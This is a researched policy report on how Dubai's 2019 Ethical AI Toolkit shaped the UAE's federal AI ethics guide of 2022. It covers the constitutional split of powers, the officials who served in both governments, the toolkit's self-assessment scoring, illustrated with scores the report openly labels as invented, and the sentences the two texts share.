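# Dubai's AI Ethics Principles and UAE Federal AI Policy

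## Who makes AI policy in the UAE, and how are Dubai and the federation connected?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Fujairah and Ras Al Khaimah. Each has its own ruler and government, and a federal government handles the matters that the constitution assigns to the union. Both levels have written ethics guidance for artificial intelligence (AI). Smart Dubai, then the Dubai government's body for digital policy, published an Ethical AI Toolkit in January 2019, with principles, guidelines and a self-assessment tool. The federation appointed a Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in 2017, and his office later issued an ethics guide dated December 2022. A federal Charter with twelve principles followed in 2024.

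The federal guide came nearly four years after Dubai's. Federal officials might have written it independently or adapted it from Dubai's text, and only comparing the two can show which. But it helps to know first which government had the power to write such guidance, and which officials could have carried Dubai's work to the federal level.

### The constitution, and where AI falls in it

The Federal Supreme Council is the federation's highest authority, and each of the seven emirates' rulers has one vote on it. Under UAE Legislation's official text of *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates*, a decision on a substantive matter needs five votes, including those of both Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Because the Council ratifies federal laws, Dubai can in effect veto them. The Cabinet, led by a prime minister, runs the federal government day to day. It drafts federal laws, issues the regulations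 under them, and supervises the federal and emirate authorities that carry them out.

Articles 120 to 122 divide the work between the two levels.

| Article | Who makes the law | Who carries it out | Subjects that AI is likely to touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | The federation | The federation | Telephone and wireless services, education, public health, electricity |
| 121 | The federation, with some room for emirate laws | Largely the emirates | Civil, penal and commercial codes, labour relations, banks, insurance, intellectual property |
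| 122 | Each emirate | Each emirate | Everything in neither list |

The "room for emirate laws" in the second row comes from Article 149. Its English is clumsy, but it appears to let an emirate legislate on Article 121 subjects as long as it respects federal priority. Under Article 151, that priority means that any part of an emirate's law that conflicts with a valid federal law is void, and the Federal Supreme Court decides disputes. The emirates must take the measures needed to carry out federal laws (Article 125) and should align their own laws with one another as far as possible (Article 118).

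The rulers signed this constitution in July 1971, and AI is in neither list. Read strictly, Article 122 therefore leaves AI to the emirates. In practice, though, governments seldom regulate AI on its own. A rule about diagnostic software is a public health rule, and a rule about who pays when an automated system injures someone would sit in the civil code. Both areas are federal. How a Dubai government department buys and uses an AI system looks like Dubai's own business, unless a federal law covers what the system does. Authority over AI policy is therefore split between the federation and the emirates. This is an inference from lists whose drafters did not have software in mind, and a court might draw the line elsewhere.

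The governments' actions since then fit that reading. In January 2024, Abu Dhabi's ruler issued an emirate-level law creating an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Lexis' *Abu Dhabi* (2024) describes the council's job as developing and implementing the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. In October 2025, the council reviewed the emirate's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025).

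The federation's 2021 Personal Data Protection Law affects any AI system that uses personal data, but it has less force than Article 151 might suggest. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the federal government had still not issued the regulations needed to put the law into operation. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi also have their own data protection commissioners, who enforce separate rules. Article 121 allows this because it lets the federation decide how far such zones are exempt from federal legislation.

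The division matters less for ethics guidance than for statutes. The priority rule in Article 151 concerns laws, regulations and resolutions, so it would not oblige Dubai to withdraw voluntary guidelines if the federation issued different ones. Nothing in the constitution stops federal officials from using an emirate's text either.

### From Smart Dubai to Digital Dubai

Aisha bint Butti bin Bishr was director general of Smart Dubai in 2018. A 2020 law gave the holder of that post general supervision of the Dubai Data Establishment, with authority to approve its policy and plans, according to Dubai Media Incorporated's *Mohammed bin Rashid amends Law on the Establishment of Dubai Data Establishment*.

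A larger merger came in June 2021, when Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as Ruler of Dubai, issued a law creating the Dubai Digital Authority, which works under the name Digital Dubai. Judging by the preamble of Government of Dubai's *Law No 9 of 2022 Regulating the Provision of Digital Services* (2022), this was Law No. 1 of 2021. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law establishing Dubai Digital Authority* describes the authority as the emirate's official body for information technology, data, smart and digital transformation, and information security. It develops, approves and manages policies and strategies in all these areas. The announcement does not mention AI by name, but AI very likely falls within this mandate.

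Five bodies came under the new authority: the Dubai Statistics Center, the Dubai Electronic Security Center, the Dubai Data Establishment, the Smart Dubai Department, and the Smart Dubai Government. Digital Dubai itself counts four, perhaps because it treats the two Smart Dubai bodies as one. The authority's legal basis may have changed again since, as the preamble to Government of Dubai's *Decree No. 13 of 2024 Establishing the Unified Digital Window* (2024) cites a newer statute, Law No. 22 of 2023 Concerning the Dubai Digital Authority.

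Sheikh Mohammed chose the authority's first director general, Hamad Obaid Al Mansoori, on the day he created it. Until then, Al Mansoori had been a federal official, the head of the national telecommunications regulator.

### The federal minister and his office

Omar Sultan Al Olama became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in the October 2017 Cabinet reshuffle. His official biography, the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, calls him the world's first AI minister. He had earlier worked in the Future Department of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, and the biography credits him with helping to develop the AI strategy that the government launched in the month he was appointed.

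In July 2020 the post expanded to include the digital economy and "remote work applications", and the AI Office, the federal office that serves the minister, changed its name to match. In 2023 Al Olama also became Director General of the Prime Minister's Office. He was still minister in October 2026. Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) gave his full title, unchanged, on 8 October, and on 14 October Christou's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026) reported that he had called, as AI minister, for the major powers to agree on rules for AI in weapons.

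The office under Al Olama has changed more than his post. On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed, acting as federal prime minister, approved a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet and is chaired by Al Olama. It takes over the functions of the AI Office, the telecommunications regulator's digital government sector, and the UAE Data Office, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. Morgan Lewis reports that the UAE Data Office had never become fully operational. The new authority's tasks include aligning federal and local entities (Ata, 2026, *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*).

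It was one of two such changes that year. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* reported that in April the federation had renamed its Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The AI Office that wrote the federal ethics guide therefore no longer exists as a separate body, but the same man leads its successor.

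### The AI Council

The UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence is a federal body that connects the minister with the emirates. The Cabinet formed it in early 2018, and Zawya's *UAE discusses AI in developing digital services* gives the launch date as 26 February. The National's *UAE Cabinet forms Artificial Intelligence Council* reported at the time that it had ten members, with Al Olama as chair and every emirate represented. The council's job was to work out where government departments could use AI, what infrastructure they would need, and how to bring AI into education.

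The council was largely a meeting place for the emirates. Gulf News' *UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence formed* lists ten members, seven of whom headed the emirates' digital government departments, including bin Bishr for Smart Dubai. Besides Al Olama, the only federal members were Al Mansoori, then still at the telecommunications regulator, and Mohammed bin Taliah of the Prime Minister's Office. Any member could have brought local work to the council, and Dubai had one seat, the same as Fujairah.

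The public accounts of the council's early meetings give no sign that members discussed Dubai's ethics work in the year before Smart Dubai published it. At the first meeting, in Abu Dhabi, members spoke about the national AI strategy and better government services. In a press release carried by Zawya, bin Bishr said that Smart Dubai had run 11 workshops for government entities. These had produced 100 possible uses of AI, of which 30 had reached a trial or were in development. She also described the council as a place to share the experience of local departments, but did not mention ethics.

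The fourth meeting, in Ajman, covered the work of a data committee and a cybersecurity committee, according to Ras Al Khaimah eGovernment Authority's *The fourth meeting of the Emirates Council for Artificial Intelligence*. Both committees were on the agenda again at the fifth meeting, in Umm Al Quwain in late 2018, by which time the council had added blockchain to its name. Bin Bishr attended the fifth meeting, where members discussed a policy for exchanging data between federal and local bodies and a cybersecurity plan that covered legislation, skills and practice. The release on Zawya does not mention ethics, although Dubai published its toolkit only weeks later.

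This silence is weak evidence, because press releases are selective and a poor substitute for minutes, and the second and third meetings may have gone differently. But it does mean that we can't identify the 2018 council as the route by which Dubai's principles reached the federal government.

In 2021, the government re-formed the council with new members. The second-phase plan had 12 subcommittees and 63 initiatives. The UAE Council for Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain lists "Federal A.I. Ethics Policy and Self-Assessment Tool" as part of this work on its own page, and names Hamad Obaid Al Mansoori as the subcommittee's chairman. He was by then running Digital Dubai and attended the council's March 2023 meeting in that capacity, as the attendance list in Gulf Today's *Adoption of AI technologies in developing digital services urged* (2023) shows. The council therefore gave the job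 of preparing a federal ethics policy to the head of the Dubai body that already had its own. Dubai's toolkit also pairs a policy with a self-assessment tool.

The subcommittee finished at least part of this work. According to an undated Unlock Blockchain report, the "Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Committee" announced at a council meeting that its ethics guideline was complete.

### People with posts on both sides

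Al Mansoori is the clearest link between the two governments on AI ethics, but he is far from the only official who serves in both. Sheikh Mohammed is Vice President and Prime Minister of the UAE and also Ruler of Dubai. As Prime Minister, he heads the Cabinet that formed the AI Council. As Ruler, he issued the law that established Digital Dubai, and he holds Dubai's vote on the Supreme Council.

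Al Olama has held several posts in Dubai while serving as a federal minister. The UAE Cabinet biography lists him as deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation, chairman of the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy, and vice chairman of Dubai's Higher Committee for Future Technology and Digital Economy. The World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* adds that he became Director General of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office in 2023. Article 62 of the constitution bars a federal minister from holding more than one official post in an emirate's government, which implies that one is acceptable. The article does not define an official post, so it is less clear whether a seat at a foundation or a chamber counts.

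With this kind of overlap, federal staff who wanted a starting point for an ethics guide would not have had to search or negotiate for Dubai's toolkit, because the head of the body that owned it was chairing their subcommittee. The overlap can also explain why a transfer might leave few written records, since the two governments have less need of formal agreements when the same few people work on both sides.

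These personal links are weak evidence that federal officials drew on Dubai's text. Sheikh Mohammed would hold both offices whether they had adapted that text, adapted a foreign one or written their own. Al Olama's post with the Crown Prince dates from 2023, after the federal guide, so it cannot have helped to produce the guide. The biographies give no dates for his posts at the foundation and the chamber. Al Mansoori moved from the federal government to Dubai, so he could as easily have taken ideas to Dubai as brought them back.

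His chairmanship of the ethics subcommittee is by far the strongest of these links, but it shows only who was responsible for the work, not who drafted it or what sources they used. His role could readily explain any whole passages that the federal guide shares with the 2019 toolkit, but without such matches it does little more than suggest a connection.

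## What did Dubai publish in 2019, and how did it fit the national strategy?

Smart Dubai released its Ethical AI Toolkit on 8 January 2019. By then federal officials had probably written most of a national AI strategy, but the Cabinet did not adopt it until April. Sources date the strategy to 2017, 2018 or 2019, so whether Dubai or the federal government seems to have acted first depends on the source.

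### Three dates for one strategy

In October 2017 the federal government announced a "UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence", and a page on the official portal still dates the launch to that month (UAE Government, 2024). The announcement was an outline, with a list of sectors and five themes. In UAE Government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the themes include forming an AI council and issuing "a government law on the safe use of AI". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with a database of AI policies, records only that the government announced the strategy's vision that month, which seems more accurate than calling it a launch.

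The full text, UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, came later. It has no publication date, but its contents point to late 2018. The AI Office describes a 2018 summer camp as finished, mentions staff courses starting in the fourth quarter of that year, and refers to the 2019 World Government Summit as still to come. *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (Song, 2023), written by a Digital Dubai author for a United Nations smart-cities initiative, also gives 2018.

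The Cabinet adopted the strategy on 21 April 2019, according to Dubai Protocol's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* (2019). Gulf News' *Cabinet clears 10-year artificial intelligence strategy* reported that the government had "launched" it at that meeting, which explains the third date. Even officials mixed up the versions of the strategy. In Express Computer's *Dubai's unique approach to AI*, a 2019 interview, Younus Al Nasser of Smart Dubai was asked about the national strategy and gave the sectors and themes of the 2017 version.

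### What the strategy asked for on ethics

Seven of the strategy's eight objectives concern the country's reputation in AI, its priority industries, start-ups, government services, talent, research and data. Most of what the AI Office said about ethics comes under the eighth, which is to "ensure strong governance and effective regulation".

Under Objective 8, the AI Council would carry out a National Governance Review. The review would cover national approaches to data management, ethics and cybersecurity, as well as the best foreign legislation and the global risks from AI. The council would also oversee the whole strategy. The objective's other two initiatives were international: a second roundtable of experts on AI governance, and an intergovernmental panel that the UAE hoped to found with France and others, like the existing panel on climate change but for AI.

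The AI Office expected ethical guidance to come from practical experience. The government would fund or broker pilots in sectors such as energy, logistics and healthcare, and would try AI in its own services. It would use what it learned to move past abstract statements to "useable guidelines for values-driven AI". Officials would then promote the guidelines abroad and reward research that followed them.

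But the strategy contains no such guidelines. The AI Office refers to "these ethical principles" without having listed any. The closest thing to a standard is a planned seal of approval for AI companies, for which the office had not yet written the requirements. The strategy also omits the 2017 promise of a law on safe use. The official account of the Cabinet meeting, Dubai Media Incorporated's *Mohammed bin Rashid*, shortens the eighth objective to "optimising AI governance and regulations" and does not mention ethics. When ministers adopted the strategy, the federal government had assigned ethics to a council but had no code, while Dubai's had been public for more than three months.

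### What was in the toolkit

According to Song, the toolkit came from Smart Dubai's AI Lab, which the agency had set up with IBM in 2017 to develop uses of AI for city services. At the launch, Smart Dubai (2019) said it had benchmarked other work and consulted government bodies and companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Google, Etisalat and PwC. Six of the seven public bodies it named belonged to Dubai. The seventh was the federal telecommunications regulator, then led by Al Mansoori, who some years later chaired the federal ethics subcommittee.

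Dubai borrowed too. Bin Bishr, Smart Dubai's director general, described its principles as "much aligned" with Google's seven, according to *AI and Ethics in the UAE* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Broad similarities between two AI codes of this period are therefore poor evidence that one came from the other.

The toolkit has four principles, which Song sets out with their twelve sub-principles.

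| Principle | Sub-principles |
|---|---|
| Ethics | AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent, and as explainable as technically possible |
| Security | They should be safe, secure and under human control; they should not be able to hurt, destroy or deceive people autonomously |
| Humanity | They should have human values and benefit society; people should plan for a future of increasingly intelligent systems |
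| Inclusiveness | Governance should be a global effort; all of society should share the benefits; systems should promote human values, freedom and dignity, and respect privacy |

Only the first principle, Ethics, comes with detailed guidance. Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, the toolkit's home page, explains that the guidelines expand on Ethics, and the self-assessment tool has the same four parts: fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. The other three principles don't have their own sections in the tool, so a developer could score full marks without completing a separate check on security or on whether the system benefits society.

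Smart Dubai intended the toolkit for government entities, for companies that supply AI to them or to the public, and for interested individuals. An open licence lets other governments adapt the self-assessment tool, even commercially, if they give credit.

### Taking one system through the tool

One of the first systems Smart Dubai assessed was a Dubai Health Authority project to detect when emergency room patients are getting worse. The agency did not publish the answers, so the scores below are invented, but the steps come from Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool*.

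The team first describes the system and classifies the decisions it makes or informs as non-significant, significant or critical. This classification determines which guidelines apply. The UAE Government's later ethics guide also uses the last two terms. It defines a significant decision as one that could have a significant impact on individuals or society, and critical decisions as the subset "of especially critical nature". These definitions are nearly circular and leave much to the team's judgement. A system that may influence which patient a doctor sees first would presumably count as critical.

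The team then rates its own performance on each of those guidelines. Full compliance earns 1 point, partial compliance 0.7, and none 0. The team can also tick the measures it has taken and answer some questions, but these do not affect the score.

The scoring then gives more weight to guidelines phrased as "should" than to those phrased as "should consider". Smart Dubai's scoring notes do not include numerical weights, so suppose they are 2 for "should" and 1 for "should consider", and that ten guidelines apply to the emergency-room system.

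| Type of guideline | Full | Partial | None | Weighted score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should" (weight 2) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9.4 | 12 |
| "Should consider" (weight 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 | 12.1 | 16 |

The result is 12.1 out of 16, or about 76%. Smart Dubai calls anything above 70% "decent" and 50% to 70% moderate, and advises teams below 50% to do more before taking the project forward. The results page puts a red box around any applicable "should" guideline for which the team has taken no measures. This system would get one such alert despite its decent score. Fully meeting that guideline would raise the score to 88%, while fully meeting the neglected "should consider" guideline instead would raise it to 82%.

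Partial compliance earns generous points. A team that rated itself "partial" on every guideline would score exactly 70% whatever the weights, and would apparently see no red boxes. Changing one answer to "full" would lift the score into the decent range. But "not applicable" earns 0 points, which may penalise a team for a guideline that is irrelevant to its system. Smart Dubai warns that a score of 100% does not mean a system is fully ethical, only that it meets a minimum set of guidelines.

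### Who used it

In February 2020, Smart Dubai (2020) reported that the tool had been applied to 18 use cases. Fifteen were at the Roads and Transport Authority, which had made the toolkit compulsory for all its AI systems. The other three were AI Lab projects: the emergency-room system, a school finder, and a program that rates the risk of customs declarations. Smart Dubai said the tool had helped the transport authority find ethical gaps it had previously missed, but gave no examples.

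The tool could find problems but not fix them. In its *Ethical AI Toolkit Request for Information* (2020), Smart Dubai asked outside organisations to help develop software to deal with the "red flags" the tool raised. Smart Dubai also named Dubai Police and the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority as formal adopters.

The electricity and water authority had applied the toolkit to 13 use cases by November 2020, with an average score of 89.95%, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit*. It set its own minimum score, and projects that fell below it got a closer look. The average is hard to interpret, partly because many of the 13 systems forecast electricity demand or solar output, look for leaks or control gas turbines, which raises fewer questions of fairness than ranking patients does. More importantly, the authority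 scored itself, and Smart Dubai stated that it would not audit or check any results.

These announcements add up to 31 use cases by the end of 2020, all in Dubai's public sector. No newer totals are available. Song wrote in 2023 that organisations had adopted the principles "efficiently and effectively across various sectors", but supported this with the figures from February 2020, including the same 17,178 website visits.

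The advisory board is nearly as hard to follow after its first years. It first met in March 2019 under Al Nasser, and Smart Dubai (2019) named eleven other members, drawn from Smart Dubai, other Dubai bodies, an OECD expert group, IBM, Microsoft, Google and a law firm. The board discussed improvements to the guidelines in early 2020. Digital Dubai's *An Update on Our Next Steps Towards Safe and Fair AI* mentions a 2021 meeting that led to a training course for officials, which appears to be the last publicly recorded meeting. In 2023 Song still said the board played a critical role, but cited nothing it had done since. Okan Geray, who reviewed Song's case study, was one of the board's original members.

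The toolkit has lasted longer, and Arabian Business still listed it among Digital Dubai's initiatives in 2025. The emirate's principles also have a small role in binding law in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone. Under the DIFC's Regulation 10, a notice about an AI system must identify any principles behind its design, and these may include the Dubai Digital Authority's. In April 2025 Dubai also launched an AI policy for all its government departments, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report*.

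### Should the guidance have been binding?

Bin Bishr argued for voluntary guidance at the launch. She said governments, companies and campaigners agreed that AI needed regulation, but the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules". Organisations needed advice in the meantime, and regulators needed time to learn. Smart Dubai added that companies were each handling ethics in their own way, and that some might hold back on research if they could not predict what governments would do. It said common guidelines would help with both problems. In 2020 Al Nasser went further, saying the guidelines should eventually become a blueprint for laws.

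Non-binding guidelines like Dubai's were common at the time. Al Tamimi & Company's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm survey from March 2020, places both Smart Dubai and the federal AI ministry in an international trend towards them. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a scholarly review from 2021, lists Dubai's guidelines beside frameworks from the European Commission, Canada and Singapore.

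Simmons & Simmons took a different view in March 2019, two months after the launch, arguing that AI already posed "very immediate and real" legal and ethical problems that called for regulation. One of the firm's examples was a project in which Dubai's education authority was working with a start-up to predict which students might drop out, how employable graduates would be, and whether teachers would succeed. Such predictions, if biased, could harm people long before the field matured. The same authority's school finder is among the 18 use cases of 2020, but the prediction system is not among those that Smart Dubai named. Under a voluntary scheme, the operator decides which systems to assess and may well leave out those that most need assessment.

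Some of the doubts came from an adviser to Smart Dubai, Andrew Collinge. In 2019 he acknowledged that critics found ethical principles too broad to be meaningful and would rather train public servants to use good judgement. "We do not necessarily disagree," he wrote. He also wondered whether Smart Dubai would still care about its toolkit in three years, and he saw no clear path to harder regulation.

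Bin Bishr's argument about immaturity is reasonable against detailed legislation in 2019, but weaker as a defence of having no checks at all, because auditors can check compliance with flexible guidelines as well as with fixed rules. The transport authority also showed that a public body could make the toolkit compulsory without waiting for a law. By 2021 Digital Dubai had moved closer to this view. It called audits "integral" to the digital economy and planned three trials of AI assurance, meaning independent evidence that a system is fair, safe or reliable.

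The argument about fragmentation holds only in part. Dubai's agencies got a shared vocabulary and list of questions, but how strictly the guidelines applied still varied among them, because one agency made the tool compulsory, another set its own pass mark, and the rest could ignore it.

### Carrying out federal policy, or filling a gap?

There is little sign that Smart Dubai wrote the toolkit on federal instructions. The toolkit's launch announcement mentions neither the national strategy nor the minister, and the strategy assigned the review of ethics to the AI Council rather than to any emirate. Dubai also did not need federal permission to advise its own departments. Collinge argued that "remote international and national government bodies" could not match a city's closeness to AI development, which suggests that Smart Dubai was not carrying out a national programme. Song's case study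 does present Dubai's AI work as aligned with the strategy, but it was written four years later.

The connection grew closer during 2019. After the advisory board's first meeting, Al Nasser said the board's goal was an ethical framework of reference for the use of AI "in the UAE", although none of the members Smart Dubai named represented a federal body. In the Express Computer interview, he said Smart Dubai was heading the AI Council's data committee and advising the council on "nationwide principles and guidelines for the ethical implementation of AI".

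This is much better evidence that Dubai influenced federal policy than the council's 2018 press releases, which do not mention ethics. It is still one official's account of his own agency's influence, and he did not say what the council did with the advice. Dubai most likely filled a gap on its own initiative first, and then began helping with the ethics work that the strategy had assigned to the council.

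## How much of the federal ethics guide of 2022 came from Dubai?

Probably about half of the federal ethics guide came from Dubai. The definitions and the principles on fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability fill roughly half of the main text, and most of that material seems to come from Dubai's 2019 toolkit. Federal officials wrote the rest or borrowed it, mostly from international bodies, and worked several of Dubai's other principles into it. They did not credit Dubai in the guide.

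### What the guide covers

The AI Office dated the guide December 2022, but the file's web address suggests it went online in March 2023. The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022) has eight principles: AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent, explainable, robust and secure, human-centred, sustainable, and protective of privacy. Each principle comes with more detailed guidelines, many with an example.

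The guide is voluntary and applies to public and private bodies. Organisations in each sector may adapt it, and the AI Office accepts no responsibility for misuse. The guide covers only AI systems that make or inform significant decisions. A decision can be significant because of its effect on one person, such as making an employee redundant, or because many similar decisions add up. A popular website's choice of what to show one visitor matters little, but a bias repeated across millions of such choices could affect society. Critical decisions have especially high stakes, such as a court's verdict on a crime that carries a life sentence.

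The guide's definition of AI also excludes some software, such as a government chatbot that follows fixed rules and gives pre-written answers. The chatbot would become an AI system under the guide if it changed how it treated customers based on past cases.

In one of the guide's examples, a bank uses AI to decide on online loan applications. The bank is the "operator", and whoever built the system is the "developer". If the loan decision counts as significant, the bank should tell applicants that an AI system made it and give them a convenient way to challenge it. The bank should also consider having a person review the challenges, letting applicants opt out, and giving them access to the reasoning. Where the technology doesn't allow a full explanation, the bank might list the factors that weighed most. If the decision is critical, the system should also have an external audit.

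### Shared sentences

Fairness and transparency appear in most AI codes, so their presence in both texts proves little. Shared whole sentences are stronger evidence of borrowing, so the table compares Smart Dubai's toolkit and self-assessment pages with their federal counterparts.

| Passage | Dubai | Federal |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence of the introduction | Ends "innovation potential across a range of fields is incredibly exciting" | The same sentence |
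| Long-term goal | Agreed policies for the "ethical use of AI not just in Dubai but around the world" | Agreed policies for the "ethical use of AI nationally and around the world" |
| Basis of the self-assessment | "Dubai's AI Ethics Guidelines" | "the UAE's AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines" |
| Owner of the self-assessment tool | "Digital Dubai Office" | "AI Office" |

The introductions also match after the first sentence. Smart Dubai wrote that a thorough discussion of AI ethics "is urgently needed", and the federal version drops only "urgently". Both governments also promise to make AI systems "as explainable as technically possible".

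The match is closest in the self-assessment tool. The AI Office's self-assessment page repeats Smart Dubai's almost word for word, including the reasons for assessing a system early, the extra weight for "should" guidelines, the statement that nobody will audit the results, and the request for feedback. The page also keeps the British spelling "organisations", while the AI Office's ethics guide uses "organizations".

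Dubai's version of the tool came first. Smart Dubai announced it at the launch in January 2019 and described its purpose in much the same words as the federal page later did. The federal page uses the AI Office's longer name, which the office adopted only in July 2020.

### The detailed guidelines

These web pages contain little of the guidance itself. For the fairness guidelines, the best evidence is the *AI Guide*, an earlier introduction to AI for organisations from the federal UAE National Program for Artificial Intelligence. Song, the Digital Dubai author of the United Nations case study, dates it to 2018. But the *AI Guide* describes Dubai's toolkit as already published, so the version now online cannot be older than January 2019. Its web address suggests a date of February 2020.

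A passage on bias summarises Dubai's fairness guidelines and names them as the source. All five points in the summary reappear as numbered guidelines in the federal ethics guide.

| Dubai's guidelines, as summarised in the *AI Guide* | Federal ethics guide, 2022 |
|---|---|
| "whether the data ingested is representative of the affected population" | "whether the data ingested is accurate and representative of the affected population" |
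| "whether decision-making processes introduce bias" | The same |
| "fairness of significant decisions informed by AI" | "Significant decisions informed by the use of AI should be fair" |
| "accessible and usable in a fair manner across user groups" | The same |
| "the effect of diversity on the development and deployment of a solution" | "the effect of diversity on the development and deployment processes" |

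The federal ethics guide has six fairness guidelines, one more than Dubai's. The extra one, at the top of the list, is about making the benefits of AI available to everyone. Two of the six have the same number, which could have happened if someone added the new guideline above Dubai's five and renumbered only some of them, though it might also be a typing mistake.

The *AI Guide* also helps to settle who borrowed from whom, because it shows that federal officials treated these phrases as Dubai's well before the ethics guide appeared. The officials were already giving the phrases a national role, since the passage moves from Dubai's guidelines to what AI providers "in the UAE" should do, as if the emirate's advice applied to the whole country.

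For the definitions and the other three principles, the evidence is less direct and comes mostly from dates. The federal definition of bias has a footnote to an online dictionary "viewed online 4th October 2018", three months before Dubai released its toolkit and more than four years before the date on the federal guide. Several other footnotes in the definitions and the first four principles have dates, and none is later than 2018.

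The bibliography has a similar break. Its first 16 entries are nearly all from 2019 to 2022, and include Microsoft's responsible AI standard and the European Commission's proposed AI Act. The other 14, none dated after 2018, include a British ethics framework for data science, a French report on algorithms and a Canadian white paper. Someone seems to have added a new reading list above an old one.

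Dubai is a much more likely source than an unpublished federal draft from 2018, though such a draft could have left the same traces. No such draft is known, whereas Smart Dubai was finishing its guidelines at that time, and its self-assessment tool relies on the same distinctive terms: "AI developer organisations", "AI operator organisations", and significant and critical decisions.

It is still uncertain how closely the definitions, the examples and most of the guidelines match. The comparison uses Smart Dubai's web pages, Song's list of principles and the summary in the *AI Guide* rather than a line-by-line reading of Dubai's 2019 guidelines document. Such a reading could raise or lower the estimate of "about half".

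### From four principles to eight

Song's list of Dubai's twelve sub-principles makes it possible to look for each of them in the federal guide.

| Dubai principle | Sub-principle | Place in the federal guide |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Fair | Principle 1 |
| Ethics | Accountable | Principle 2 |
| Ethics | Transparent | Principle 3 |
| Ethics | Explainable | Principle 4 |
| Security | Safe, secure and controllable by humans | A guideline under principle 5 |
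| Security | Unable to hurt, destroy or deceive humans autonomously | A guideline under principle 5 |
| Humanity | Human values and benefit to society | The headline of principle 6 |
| Humanity | A plan for increasingly intelligent AI | None |
| Inclusiveness | Governance as a global effort | Only traces, such as cooperation between nations on autonomous weapons |
| Inclusiveness | Benefits shared throughout society | Partly in principles 1 and 7 |
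| Inclusiveness | Human values, freedom and dignity | Partly in principles 6 and 8 |
| Inclusiveness | Respect for privacy | The headline of principle 8 |

Eight of the twelve reappear in nearly the same words. Three survive only in part or in scattered form, and one is missing.

In Dubai's toolkit, only the Ethics principle had detailed guidelines. The AI Office fixed this weakness in the federal guide by writing guidelines for all eight of its principles, so teams also get specific advice on security and privacy. For example, operators should test how a system behaves in unexpected situations, have a fallback plan, and decide who in the organisation can see personal data.

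The federal guide omits Dubai's principle of planning for increasingly intelligent AI. It contains nothing about artificial general intelligence, or about preparing for systems much more capable than those of 2022. The nearest passages, on human control, recommend that people make the final decisions and always be able to shut down a harmful system in extreme cases. Although these measures are not a plan for more advanced AI, they might well be useful with it. The AI Office did not explain the omission. Its officials may have thought the subject too speculative for a practical guide, or may have run out of room.

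The seventh principle, on sustainability, has no real precedent in Dubai's list. Under its guidelines, developers should estimate their systems' energy use and carbon emissions, and consider using smaller models and running computations when and where electricity is cleaner. Much of the fifth principle's material on technical robustness also seems new, including protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from.

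Other additions come from international texts, sometimes almost verbatim. The warning that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" and several sentences on privacy are from the 2019 guidelines of the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI. A passage on privacy impact assessments follows UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The guide also takes advice from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, on "affective" systems, which detect or influence emotions. According to this advice, designers should study the ethics of using such systems to nudge people before deploying them, and the systems should be able to tell whether a user is a child.

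The federal guide is therefore a compilation, and Dubai is its largest identifiable source. In places, the material from different sources does not fit together. Some of the European text has neither "should" nor "should consider", the phrases that determine a guideline's weight in the self-assessment tool, so it is unclear how much weight a team should give a guideline that begins "Be mindful" or "Keep in mind". The AI Office also restricted the guide to significant decisions, yet one guideline advises operators to consider an appeals procedure "even for non-significant decisions". This may be left over from Dubai's scheme, since Dubai's tool has a category for such decisions.

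### Collaboration and credit

One published source describes how the two governments worked together. Song lists the federal guide among the policies that support Dubai's principles and writes that the AI Office launched it "in collaboration with Dubai AI Lab", the unit behind the toolkit, and with reference to Dubai's guidelines.

Song was in a good position to know, since the interviewees for the case study included Younus Al Nasser, who had led Smart Dubai's ethics board, and the product manager of Digital Dubai's AI ethics project. But every listed interviewee worked for a Dubai body, and Digital Dubai had an interest in showing that its work had spread. The case study is also careless in places. For example, it describes the self-assessment tool as a measure of an organisation's "AI readiness", but it rates the ethics of a single system.

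On this point, though, the other evidence supports Song. The texts match, and the head of Digital Dubai chaired the federal subcommittee responsible for an ethics policy and self-assessment tool, so the two sides very likely worked together. Song does not say what the collaboration involved, and it could have been anything from joint drafting to permission to reuse a file.

The federal publications do not indicate any of this. None of the 30 entries in the UAE Government's bibliography is from Dubai. The guide's licence requires anyone who reuses the text to credit the AI Council as its owner, while the self-assessment page names the AI Office as the owner of the tool.

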